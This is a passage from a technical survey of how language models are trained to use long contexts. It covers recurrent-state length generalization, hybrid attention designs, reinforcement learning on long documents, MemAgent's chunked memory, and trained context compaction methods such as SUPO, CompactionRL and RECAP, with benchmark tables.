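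A recurrent model has no fixed context window, yet its predictions often deteriorate beyond the lengths it saw in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) attributes this to states that the model didn't encounter in training. In one small Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048 tokens, the spread of the numbers in the state had nearly doubled by token 8,192. The remedy was to start most training sequences from the final state of an unrelated sequence instead of from zero. After 500 steps of this training, about 0.1 percent of the pretraining budget, the models predicted text well up to 128,000 tokens.

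This is the recurrent counterpart of training on unseen RoPE angles, and it takes even less compute. But a model that can keep processing longer input does not necessarily remember it. With a related method, a model with 780 million parameters learned to retrieve a five-digit number from 256,000 tokens, a task that requires storing very little. In a copying test on strings three times longer than those in training, the remedy raised the share of characters copied correctly from 27 percent to only 47 percent.

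### Why hybrids keep some full attention

Hybrid models combine full-attention layers with layers that use less memory, either because they are recurrent or because their attention is limited to a sliding window. If only 20 of the 80 layers in the example kept full attention, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 328 GB to about 82 GB, plus a little for the other layers.

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of hybrid, each with equal numbers of full-attention and efficient-attention layers, to find which layers let a model use distant text. When they restricted the full-attention layers to about 2,000 tokens, the models became much worse at predicting text that depends on distant passages. Restricting the efficient-attention layers in the same way changed little, even when those layers were recurrent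 and could in principle carry information from any distance.

All six hybrids approached the same long-context performance with enough training, but those with large sliding windows took longest. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get less practice at retrieval. Retrieval heads did form later in these models. The study is weak evidence that hybrids catch up at full scale, because its largest model had fewer than 700 million parameters.

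### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax's large hybrid model, MiniMax-Text-01, mixed linear and full attention, but the company's next series, M2, returned to full attention in every layer. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (October 2025), Sun explained that the earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combined several pieces of information. Linear attention also had less mature software, was more sensitive to low numerical precision, and made it harder to reuse the stored results of earlier text.

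MiniMax also tried converting M2 to a hybrid with sliding-window attention after pretraining. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that none of the attempts matched full attention, though they used hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens and varied the proportion and arrangement of the windows.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, finding common words, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
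| RULER, finding common words, 128K | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several questions, 128K | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating with a grammar book in context | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The full-attention model still led after fine-tuning, scoring 54.7 to the hybrid's 50.2 on SWE-bench and 32.5 to 21.0 on a set of simulated telecom support tasks. The hybrid did better on some shorter agent tasks, so a team that tested only those might have chosen it.

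Sun's explanation is that retrieval heads form early in pretraining and later training can hardly change them. This fits the evidence that retrieval heads mostly survive context extension, though Sun doesn't report an experiment that isolates the cause. A conversion could leave those heads with full attention, but the team found it nearly impossible to identify them all.

### How binding the choice is

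Eight months later, MiniMax published the sparse attention design it uses in its M3 model, including the largely successful conversion. This attempt probably went better than the earlier one because a learned indexer imitates the existing heads and can still pass on a token from anywhere in the context. A sliding window hides distant text from a head whatever its content, so a retrieval head in that layer loses its function. Pretraining therefore seems to restrict later changes mainly when they remove connections the model already relies on.

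Even the successful conversions took hundreds of billions of training tokens. MiniMax used 400 billion and DeepSeek 946 billion, while the K2 Team's entire RL run for search used about 5 billion. Neither company shows that it needed so many, but in practice RL starts with whatever architecture the earlier stages leave. DeepSeek kept sparse attention on throughout V3.2's post-training. Some flaws also appear only during RL. Sun recalls that linear attention caused serious numerical problems during RL on an earlier MiniMax model, M1.

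The architecture also determines how long RL rollouts can practically be. With a cache 2 percent as large, the 2,048 rollouts of a million tokens each in the earlier example would need about 13 TB of memory instead of 671 TB.

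## Reinforcement learning on long inputs

Context extension trains a model to predict the next token in long texts, which rarely requires it to work out an answer from passages far apart. Reinforcement learning can train that skill directly by putting a whole document in the context and rewarding correct answers about it. If this training makes a model accurate at lengths where it used to fail, context extension alone doesn't determine the effective context length.

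### Learning from the final answer

In a typical set-up, the model reads a long document and a question with a known answer, writes out its reasoning and then answers. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QwenLong-L1*, gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the correct one exactly or a small model judged the two equivalent, and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each question eight times, and GRPO gives each attempt the score

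(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

This signal is especially imprecise on long documents, because a wrong attempt often contains many correct steps, and training penalises those along with the mistake. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory at Alibaba, found that correct and wrong attempts overlapped more in wording for long financial reports (45 on a 100-point scale) than for short competition mathematics (28).

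Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) proved in *LongRLVR* that the learning signal for finding evidence can almost vanish. Suppose a model uses each needed passage independently with probability p, and earns the reward only if it uses all of them. The signal for any one passage is then proportional to p(1 − p)q, where q is the probability that the model uses all the others. With p = 0.3, this expression equals 0.21 if the question needs one passage, but only 0.21 × 0.3³, or about 0.006, if it needs four. Document length affects the signal through p and q, which both fall as more text makes each passage harder to find.

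Their remedy is to have the model first list the labels of the passages it considers relevant. It earns part of the reward for listing the right ones, even if its answer is wrong. In the example, a reward of 0.1 per correct passage would add 0.021 to the signal, nearly four times what the answer contributes.

### How much RL has improved long-document scores

Wan and colleagues started from two R1-Distill-Qwen models, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned them on 5,305 worked examples, then ran RL on 1,591 questions, with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens at first and 60,000 later. Fine-tuning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 65.6 to 68.7, and RL raised it further to 70.7. The tests allowed inputs of up to 120,000 tokens, but the average input in each benchmark was between 5,000 and 30,000, so these scores are weak evidence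 of how the models handle very long documents.

The follow-up used 14,100 questions and raised the input limit from 20,000 to 60,000 and then 120,000 tokens. Its base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, already had a 256K window. The average score on six benchmarks rose by 9.9 points, 7.7 of them in the first stage. On MRCR, the test with several nearly identical needles, the score rose from 51.3 to 76.4 in the first stage and to 83.0 by the end. Practice on similar tasks may explain part of this, because the training data included needle questions about long dialogues. Longer training inputs mattered more on CorpusQA, which requires combining information across about 93,000 tokens. The first stage accounted for 4.1 of the 9.7 points gained on that benchmark.

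In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the training questions harder instead of lengthening the inputs, which they kept near 16,000 tokens. Their KeyChain data hides the question in the documents. The model gets a random 32-character key, looks up the next key in the text, and follows the chain until it reaches a question, which it must answer from the same documents. False chains lead to other questions. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 48.9 to 72.4 on five question-answering sets with inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

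In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding only the answer can be enough if the data are varied. They trained on about 14,000 questions of eight kinds, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Most rewards gave partial credit for the share of correct words, and the researchers kept only questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answered correctly in some but not all of four attempts. These two choices probably kept the training signal from vanishing. But ordinary RL doesn't always help. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), it raised Qwen3-8B's score on LongBench v2 only from 31.6 to 31.8.

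| Study | Base model | Longest training input | Before | Fine-tuning only | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60K | 65.6 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | about 16K | 48.9 | – | 72.4 |
| *QwenLong-L1.5* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 120K | 61.9 | – | 71.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 64K | 75.2 | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 64K | 61.8 | – | 68.2 |

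Each row uses its own set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a row. The row for Chen and colleagues gives the average score on RULER's question-answering task at 32K, 64K and 128K. They also trained a model with RL on the same data, rewarding only the answer, and it scored 73.2, two points below the base model.

Their supervised comparison is the cleaner of the two because fine-tuning and RL used the same questions. Wan and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also leave less for RL to improve. When they first fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on long documents, RL added only 0.3 points, bringing the score to 67.4. RL brought the version fine-tuned on shorter documents to 68.2.

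### Retrieval, habits or more reasoning

A higher score may mean that the model finds passages more reliably, has learned habits such as planning and rereading, or writes more before answering.

The best evidence that retrieval is a bottleneck comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-1M with rewards for its answers, for listing the needed passages, or for both. With only the answer reward, the share of needed passages that the model listed soon stopped rising, and its answers stopped improving too. With only the passage reward, its LongBench v2 score rose quickly but later fell, so better retrieval alone wasn't enough. With both rewards, the score kept improving and reached 38.6, compared with 32.4 for the answer reward alone.

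Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the KeyChain questions by replacing them with the same number of ordinary ones and keeping the rest of the training the same. The average score dropped from 72.4 to 66.2. In their published examples, the model trained on KeyChain questions split the question into steps and rechecked doubtful passages, while the other model mixed searching with reasoning and made more mistakes. But such habits don't guarantee better answers. Wan and colleagues counted how often their models consulted the text, set subgoals, backtracked and checked results. All four became more common during RL as accuracy rose, but fine-tuning also made them more common without a matching gain in accuracy.

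Longer reasoning probably explains much of the largest gain. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't normally reason at length before answering, but RL taught it to. Xu and colleagues used the published KeyChain data to train three Qwen3 models that already reasoned this way. The models' averages on the same five question-answering sets rose by only 1.9 to 4.2 points, compared with 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the Qwen3 models started from higher scores and the two teams used different training settings and scoring rules.

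But longer reasoning can't explain all of the gains. In one experiment in *QwenLong-L1.5*, balancing the tasks in each batch and scoring each kind of task separately slowed the growth in length of a 4-billion-parameter model's responses. The model still averaged 58.6, compared with 56.1 after ordinary GRPO. To separate the effect of length from other effects, researchers would have to compare base and trained models that write equally long reasoning, and these studies don't report that comparison.

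The gains also don't extend to every use of long input. On GraphWalks, Xu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model improved only from 66.0 to 67.8, and their 8-billion-parameter model fell from 42.3 to 41.0, even though both had been trained to follow chains of keys, which resembles following links through a graph.

### Comparing with the base model at many attempts

If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model should match the RL-trained model when given enough attempts. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind for long documents. Wan and colleagues report that their 14-billion-parameter model answered 73.7 percent of questions correctly at least once in two attempts, but they don't give this figure for its base model.

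Xu and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter model only on questions that the base model had solved at least once in four attempts. This indirect evidence makes elicitation of existing abilities a natural explanation for the model's gains, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned to solve test questions it could never solve before.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which tested short mathematics problems, RL after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised both. Whether RL adds new ability may therefore depend on the training that preceded it, so the same comparison would be worth making on long documents. That test would need open-ended questions. LongBench v2 offers four options per question, so a model that guessed at random would almost always be right at least once in 32 attempts.

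### Whether the usable length moves

In Wang and colleagues' RULER tests, the gain from RL grew with input length. Qwen2.5-7B's score stayed at 95 with 4,000 tokens, but rose from 81.8 to 86.2 with 64,000 and from 69.4 to 76.8 with 128,000. With a threshold of 85, its effective context length doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. However, the trained model could write up to 8,192 tokens before answering, while the prompt pushed the base model to answer at once. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, accuracy rose by 14.1 points on inputs below 16,000 tokens and by a similar 14.8 points on inputs of 32,000 to 64,000.

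The evidence reward from Chen and colleagues had a larger effect. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B-1M's score fell 26 points between 32K and 128K; after training, it fell 12. With a threshold of 75, the model's effective length rose from 32K to at least 128K, twice the longest training input. But the model already had a million-token window before RL, so RL helped it use more of the window that context extension had already provided.

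In a separate test, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, hid the articles needed for a two-step question among irrelevant ones and increased the amount of text up to the limit of each model's context window. Each score below is the percentage correct on 128 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Model | 28K | 56K | 112K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.6 | 46.9 | 23.4 |
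| The same model after QwenLong-L1's training | 72.7 | 60.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 44.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, with further context extension | 53.9 | 55.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, with further context extension | 50.0 | 57.0 | 50.0 |

RL helped the 32-billion-parameter model most at 56,000 tokens, close to its longest training input, but accuracy still collapsed at 112,000. Further context extension kept the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy nearly level up to 112,000 tokens. It helped the larger model less at the two longer lengths and lowered its score at 28,000. This is the closest thing to a comparison of RL with further context extension, but it is rough because the models and their other training differ.

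Wang and colleagues report RULER scores that seem to contradict this. At 128K, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.9 before the training and 70.2 after it. But they applied YaRN's position scaling to the trained model at that length and apparently not to the base model. At 32K, where neither model used YaRN, the base model scored slightly higher, 88.9 to 86.8.

RL can therefore raise the effective context length by a factor of two to four on some tests. But RL did not make any model in these experiments use text beyond the window that the model or a position-scaling method already provided.

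### Reading in pieces with MemAgent

Yu and colleagues avoided the window by never showing the model the whole document. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The harness splits the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens and starts with an empty memory.
2. The model receives the question, the current memory and the next chunk, and writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens.
3. The new memory replaces the old one, and the harness discards the chunk.
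4. After the last chunk, the model receives only the question and the memory, and answers.

Each request fits into 8,192 tokens, with 1,024 for the question, 5,000 for the chunk, 1,024 for the memory and 1,024 for the output. The remaining 120 or so go to fixed instructions. Each chunk takes the same amount of computation to read, so total computation grows only in proportion to the document's length.

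The memory is ordinary text, so RL can train the model to write it. The model reads each document 16 times, and a program checks only the final answers. Every memory the model wrote during an attempt receives that attempt's reward minus the average for the 16 attempts. Training began with 32,768 questions on texts of about 30,000 tokens and continued with 2,560 questions on texts of up to 60,000 tokens, or 12 chunks. The longest test had 3.5 million tokens, or about 700 chunks.

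| Percentage correct | 7K | 112K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, whole text | 75.0 | 44.5 | 2.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B with a search for eight articles | 78.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 |
| MemAgent-14B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |

If lost facts explain the whole decline, each overwrite lost a needed fact only about 0.02 percent of the time. Accuracy also held up when one fact was at the start of the text and the other at the end. RL training was essential, because without it the same procedure beat reading the whole text but its accuracy still declined substantially with length. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) found the same with a 3-billion-parameter model.

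The context window stayed at 8K tokens throughout. RL taught the model to choose which few facts to carry from one request to the next, and the harness repeated that step 700 times. The search row shows that the questions required little of the text, since an untrained model that saw only eight retrieved articles came within about six points of MemAgent at 3.5 million tokens.

### When the memory is too small

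MemAgent doesn't keep the text it reads, so it can lose facts it needs later. In one case, it had to find the headquarters of the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier. By the time it read about the company, its memory was full of other firms' addresses. It added the right entry at the end, where the length limit cut it off, and later answered with another firm's city.

The answer to another question was the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. The model read that Brian Doyle-Murray was Bill Murray's older brother, but discarded the fact because it hadn't yet identified Doyle-Murray as the guest star. A larger memory might have prevented the first error. To avoid the second, the model would have had to keep facts before their relevance was clear, or reread the text.

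These problems matter more when a task needs many facts. *QwenLong-L1.5* reports that MemAgent-14B scored 3.1 on MRCR between 512K and a million tokens, and 9.7 on CorpusQA at a million. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the whole text in its window, scored 39.5 on MRCR and 53.1 on CorpusQA. Gemini is a much stronger model, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the gap, but MemAgent's nearly constant accuracy on two-step questions doesn't carry over to these tasks.

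Training on whole documents also improved the model's ability to read documents in pieces. With a similar memory procedure, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 4.2 on the same MRCR range before any of the new training. After RL on whole inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, with no practice at writing memories, it scored 17.1. Later stages, including RL on the memory procedure, raised the score to 22.5. Much of the apparent skill at managing memory may therefore come from reading each piece well.

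## Compaction and how it is trained

MemAgent reads an existing document, so the harness can split the text in advance. An agent on a long task builds up its history as it works, so the harness has to shorten that history partway through. Many harnesses do this by compaction, in which the model summarizes the history. Most capable models can write a usable summary when asked, but developers now also train models on compaction. That training is one of the most direct tests of whether an agent can learn to get past its context limit.

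### The compaction cycle

Compaction repeats four steps:

1. The agent works as usual while the harness counts the tokens in its context. Compaction starts when the count passes a trigger, which the developers set at or below the size of the window.
2. The harness adds a message asking for a summary of the work so far, and the model writes one.
3. The harness builds a new context from the original instructions, the summary and, in many designs, the last few steps word for word. It drops everything else.
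4. The agent continues from the new context. When this fills up too, the next summary has to cover the previous summary as well as the newer steps.

The agent from the earlier example starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 3,500 at each step. With a context budget of 80,000 tokens, its first window lasts 17 steps. If the summary takes 1,000 tokens and the harness keeps the last two steps, the next window starts at 28,000 tokens and lasts another 14 steps. Three compactions give the agent 59 steps in total, compared with 51 in an uncompacted window of 200,000 tokens.

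Summary prompts can be long or short. In CompactionRL, Li and colleagues ask for nine items, including the user's request, the files examined or changed, the errors encountered and the remaining work, and they tell the model to preserve exact commands and error messages where they matter. Their harness also keeps the last two steps. Removing those steps lowered the trained agent's score only from 66.4 to 66.0, so its summaries must have contained most of what it needed.

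Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how compaction has changed in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users of an early version had to type a command to start compaction, and the summary then became the new input. Codex now compacts automatically at a set limit by calling a special service on OpenAI's servers. The service returns a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so users can no longer read everything the model carries forward.

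### How compaction enters reinforcement learning

Without compaction, a rollout is one continuous text, and RL makes the model's part of that text more or less likely depending on the final reward. With compaction, the model writes its later actions without seeing most of the earlier ones, so the training software has to split the rollout into segments. Each segment starts with the task and the previous summary, if there is one, continues with tool calls and their results, and ends with a new summary or the final answer. A rollout with two compactions has three segments.

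Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, proved that this split is exact. The probability of a whole rollout is a product with one factor for each thing the model wrote, given the context it saw at the time. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the direction in which to change the model's weights is the average, over rollouts, of

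reward × (sum over segments of the sum over outputs of ∇ log *p*(output | context at the time))

Here ∇ log *p* is the change in weights that makes an output more likely. A summary is also an output, so the final reward trains it just as it trains a tool call. Existing RL software can process each segment as an ordinary rollout.

*ReSum* (2025) used 1,000 training questions to train search agents only to continue from summaries that another model wrote. A model that instead learns from its own summaries can find out which information it needs in later steps.

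The weakness, as in RL on long documents, is that a single reward covers every summary and action in a rollout. An excellent summary counts as bad if the rollout later fails for another reason, and a poor one counts as good if the agent recovers by searching again. These errors should average out over many rollouts, but long rollouts take a lot of compute, and training runs contain only thousands of them.

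### SUPO

Lu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, called their method SUPO. The model attempts each task eight times, and every token in all segments of an attempt gets that attempt's GRPO score, called its advantage, A.

Let ρ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. SUPO maximises the average, over all tokens in the group, of

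min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. Once training has made a token in a successful attempt 1.28 times as likely, it gets no further credit for raising that probability, which stops one batch from changing the model too much.

The group average counts attempts rather than segments, so the model learns more from long successes, the cases that show it how to use summaries. Suppose one attempt succeeds after three segments and seven fail after one each. The average reward over attempts is 1/8, and the successful attempt's advantage is 2.65. If the average counted segments, it would be 3/10 and the advantage would drop to 1.53. On web research, averaging over segments gave a final score of 49 percent, compared with 53 percent for averaging over attempts.

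SUPO also ignores attempts that reach the maximum number of steps or summaries without an answer. When Lu and colleagues counted these as failures instead, the model learned to avoid summarising and tried to finish within one window, and the research score fell to 44 percent. But Cursor, which makes a code editor and the Composer models that run in it, saw no benefit in small trials from ignoring overlong attempts and kept them in training, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

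The table compares SUPO with ordinary RL in a single window. CodeGym is a set of artificial programming puzzles that the model must solve through many small function calls. BrowseComp-Plus pairs hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents to search. The SWE-bench result comes from the 2026 conference version, *Beyond the Context Window*.

| Test | Training | Windows | Before | After | Tool calls |
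|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | Ordinary RL | 1 × 32K | 32.0 | 44.5 | 52.1 |
| CodeGym | SUPO | 8 × 4K | 32.8 | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Ordinary RL | 1 × 64K | 28.0 | 39.0 | 6.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | SUPO | 3 × 64K | 31.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Ordinary RL | 1 × 32K | 43.6 | 48.0 | 27.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | SUPO | 10 × 32K | 46.8 | 55.0 | 74.9 |

The two methods had the same total amount of text to work with only on CodeGym, where SUPO solved about four more of the 128 problems. On the other two tests, the SUPO agent could read and write several times as much text as the other agent, and it made nearly three times as many tool calls.

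In the published summaries, training changed what the agent recorded. One CodeGym puzzle required the agent to compare the heights of every pair of students in a class. Before training, its summary recorded how many pairs it had counted but not which pairs it had already compared, so it couldn't resume correctly. After training, the summary also named the next pair. On one research question, the agent found the decisive article both before and after training, but it included the names of the article's authors in its summary only after training.

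Lu and colleagues also tested each BrowseComp-Plus model with more windows than it had in training, which helps separate learning to compact from learning to search.

| Percentage correct | 1 window | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | One 192K window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28 | 31 | 33 | 37 | 37 | 30 |
| Ordinary RL | 39 | 43 | 44 | 49 | 50 | 46 |
| SUPO | 35 | 53 | 56 | 59 | 60 | 52 |

Going from one window to 24 raised the untrained model's score by nine points, the score of the model trained with ordinary RL by 11, and the SUPO model's score by 25. SUPO training allowed at most three windows, so the model could apply what it had learned to longer chains of summaries. The test had 100 questions, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about five points. SUPO's 10-point lead over ordinary RL at 24 windows suggests an advantage but does not establish one.

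As the last column shows, the SUPO model scored 52 in a single 192K-token window with no compaction, almost the same as with three compacted windows. Much of what it learned was evidently how to keep searching for longer. Ordinary RL couldn't teach this in a 64K window, and the number of tool calls fell during that training. A model trained with ordinary RL in a 192K window might have learned this too, but Lu and colleagues didn't train one.

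### CompactionRL

SUPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. CompactionRL, by Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University, instead assigns credit using PPO, an older RL method in which a second network, the critic, estimates at any point in an attempt how likely that attempt is to succeed. If the estimate rises after a tool call, the call was probably useful.

The method for turning these estimates into credit is called generalised advantage estimation. Let δ be the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next or, at the last token, the difference between the reward and the final estimate. A token's advantage is

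A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

where δ₀ is the change at the token itself, δ₁ the change at the next one, and so on. The constants γ and λ control how quickly credit fades with distance. When the software splits a rollout into segments, this sum would stop at the end of each segment, and the final result would never reach the earlier ones. CompactionRL carries the result back across the gap, multiplied by γλ raised to the number of later tokens.

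Over such distances, λ has to be extremely close to 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, credit would practically vanish within 1,000 tokens. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5*l*), where *l* is the length in tokens, so λ is 1 − 1/30,000 when *l* is 20,000. Suppose the critic's estimate stays at 0.5 until the end and the attempt then succeeds, so the last δ is 0.5. A summary with 10,000 tokens after it gets 0.72 × 0.5, or 0.36. One with 40,000 tokens after it gets 0.13. Earlier summaries still receive credit, but less, because more could have happened between them and the end. Li and colleagues call this an approximation to assigning credit over the whole rollout.

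CompactionRL's other change is to give every token the same weight in the training loss, regardless of segment length. Averaging the loss within each segment first would make a token in a 2,000-token segment count four times as much as one in an 8,000-token segment.

Both changes improved results on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. With compaction at test time, the model scored 59.8 on SWE-bench Verified before RL and 66.4 after training with the full method. It scored 60.0 when trained without equal token weights and 63.0 when trained without credit across segments. Li and colleagues' own version of SUPO, with nearly the same number of rollouts, scored 61.8. SUPO as Lu and colleagues describe it already weights tokens equally, so its lower score is presumably due to its lack of a critic.

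The main experiment separates several possible sources of the gain. It also includes the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Flash had a 64K context window and Air had an 80K window, with up to three compactions.

| Training and test condition | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
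|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL, no compaction | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| No RL, compaction at test time | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary RL, no compaction | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary RL, compaction at test time | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| RL with compaction, summaries left out of the loss | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

For Air on SWE-bench, four steps contributed roughly equally to the improvement. Untrained compaction added 2.0 points, ordinary RL 2.7, practice at continuing from summaries 2.0, and training the summaries themselves 1.9. On Terminal-Bench, practice at continuing from summaries didn't help either model, while training the summaries added 4.5 points for Air and 7.8 for Flash.

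Ordinary RL can make a model worse at working with compaction, as it did with Flash. In a single window, RL raised Flash's SWE-bench score from 47.3 to 52.5. Turning compaction on lowered the score to 48.2, below the 50.5 that the untrained model reached in the same harness. The larger model showed no such loss, so single-window training doesn't always cause this problem. When RL included compaction, Flash scored 54.5, even without any training on the summaries.

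All these SWE-bench scores come from the same 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a difference of two points is four tasks. Repeated evaluations of one trained model typically varied by 0.4 to 2.7 points. That spread doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is about 3.5 points for a single score near 60 but smaller when comparing scores on the same tasks. Li and colleagues also repeated the training with two random seeds and got similar results. The full gain of 6.6 points for Air is fairly convincing, but the individual two-point steps within it are not.

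### Comparing the next steps with the full history

Instead of waiting for the end of the task, a developer can check whether a summary changes what the agent does next. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, built a training method on this idea. After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. The software then computes how likely the same model would have been to write each of those tokens if it still had the earlier context, and adds this advantage to the usual one:

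A = ln *p*(token | earlier context) − ln *p*(token | summary)

If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the earlier context and 0.3 with the summary, the advantage is ln 2, or 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. The summary gets a penalty that grows with the total difference between the two sets of probabilities over later steps. Neither signal requires extra rollouts.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and averaged four evaluations on 150 research questions and all 500 SWE-bench tasks.

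| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One 128K window | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Ordinary RL | One 128K window | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| None | 32K with compaction | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| RL with the final reward only | 32K with compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP | 32K with compaction | 62.8 | 51.1 |

When Jiang and colleagues used only the final reward, applied as in SUPO, the software score rose by one point. Li and colleagues' version of SUPO gained two points on SWE-bench and none on Terminal-Bench. Lu and colleagues had reported a gain of more than eight points on SWE-bench, with a larger model than Qwen3.5-4B and up to ten windows. Uniform credit seems to work much less reliably on software than Lu and colleagues' results alone suggest. Other researchers are also looking for finer signals. *Self-Credit* (2026), for example, assigns credit to individual turns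 and uses SUPO as a baseline.

The two parts of RECAP improved scores much more together than separately. Compared with training on the final reward alone, training the summaries by their effect on later steps changed scores by −1.5 points on research and +1.1 on software. Training only the later steps added 2.1 and 0.3 points, and combining the two added 4.6 and 4.3. A plausible explanation is that the model has to learn what to write in a summary and how to use it at the same time.

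### Compaction against a longer window

If trained compaction gets around the context limit, a larger window should add little. To test this, Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with ordinary RL in a 160K-token window without compaction. They then evaluated each model both with and without compaction.

| GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench, four 80K windows | SWE-bench, one 160K window | Terminal-Bench, four 80K windows | Terminal-Bench, one 160K window |
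|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 59.8 | 59.5 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary RL at 160K | 62.8 | 64.0 | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 24.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that trained compaction is more effective than a longer training window. In their central comparison, the CompactionRL model scored 66.4 with a spread of 0.7, and the long-window model scored 64.0 with a spread of 0.8, a difference of about five tasks. But CompactionRL's four windows of 80K can hold up to 320K tokens in total, twice as much as the long window. When the researchers limited the CompactionRL model to one compaction, and so to 160K tokens in total, it scored 65.3 with a spread of 1.5. Its lead over the long-window model was then 1.3 points, or fewer than three tasks.

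On SWE-bench, each model also did best in the format it had trained in. The compaction-trained model scored 61.8 in one long window, below the model trained in that format, and 59.1 in a single 80K window without compaction. Most of its advantage therefore depended on using compaction. On Terminal-Bench, the compaction-trained model scored higher than the other model in both formats, which suggests that some of its improvement was more general.

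RECAP's experiment gives both methods the same total context, since four windows of 32K add up to 128K, and the single long window scored higher. When trained on the final reward alone, compaction trailed the long window by 5.6 points on research questions and 8.7 on software. RECAP narrowed the research gap to one point, well within the spread of three to four points. On software it still trailed by 4.4 points, or 22 tasks, where the spreads were about one point.

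For the same total amount of text, trained compaction comes close to a long window on some tasks and falls behind on others. Its clear benefit is that it needs only a quarter to half of the context at any one time, so rollouts take less compute and an agent can continue after even the longest window would have been full. Training for compaction also makes performance depend less on window size. With the total fixed at 128K, Jiang and colleagues' research agent scored between 60 and 63 percent with windows of 16K, 32K and 64K. The agent trained in one 128K window did considerably worse when it had to compact.

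### Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor trains its Composer models in the harness its customers use. When the context reaches the trigger, the model gets a short request to summarise, has room to think, and then writes the new context. The harness adds the current plan and the remaining tasks. As in SUPO, the final reward applies to every token in the chain. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush compared this "self-summarization" with a carefully tuned instruction of several thousand tokens that asked for nearly a dozen sections. Compacted contexts averaged more than 5,000 tokens with the instruction and about 1,000 with the trained model. On hard programming tasks, with triggers at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, the trained summaries halved the error due to compaction.

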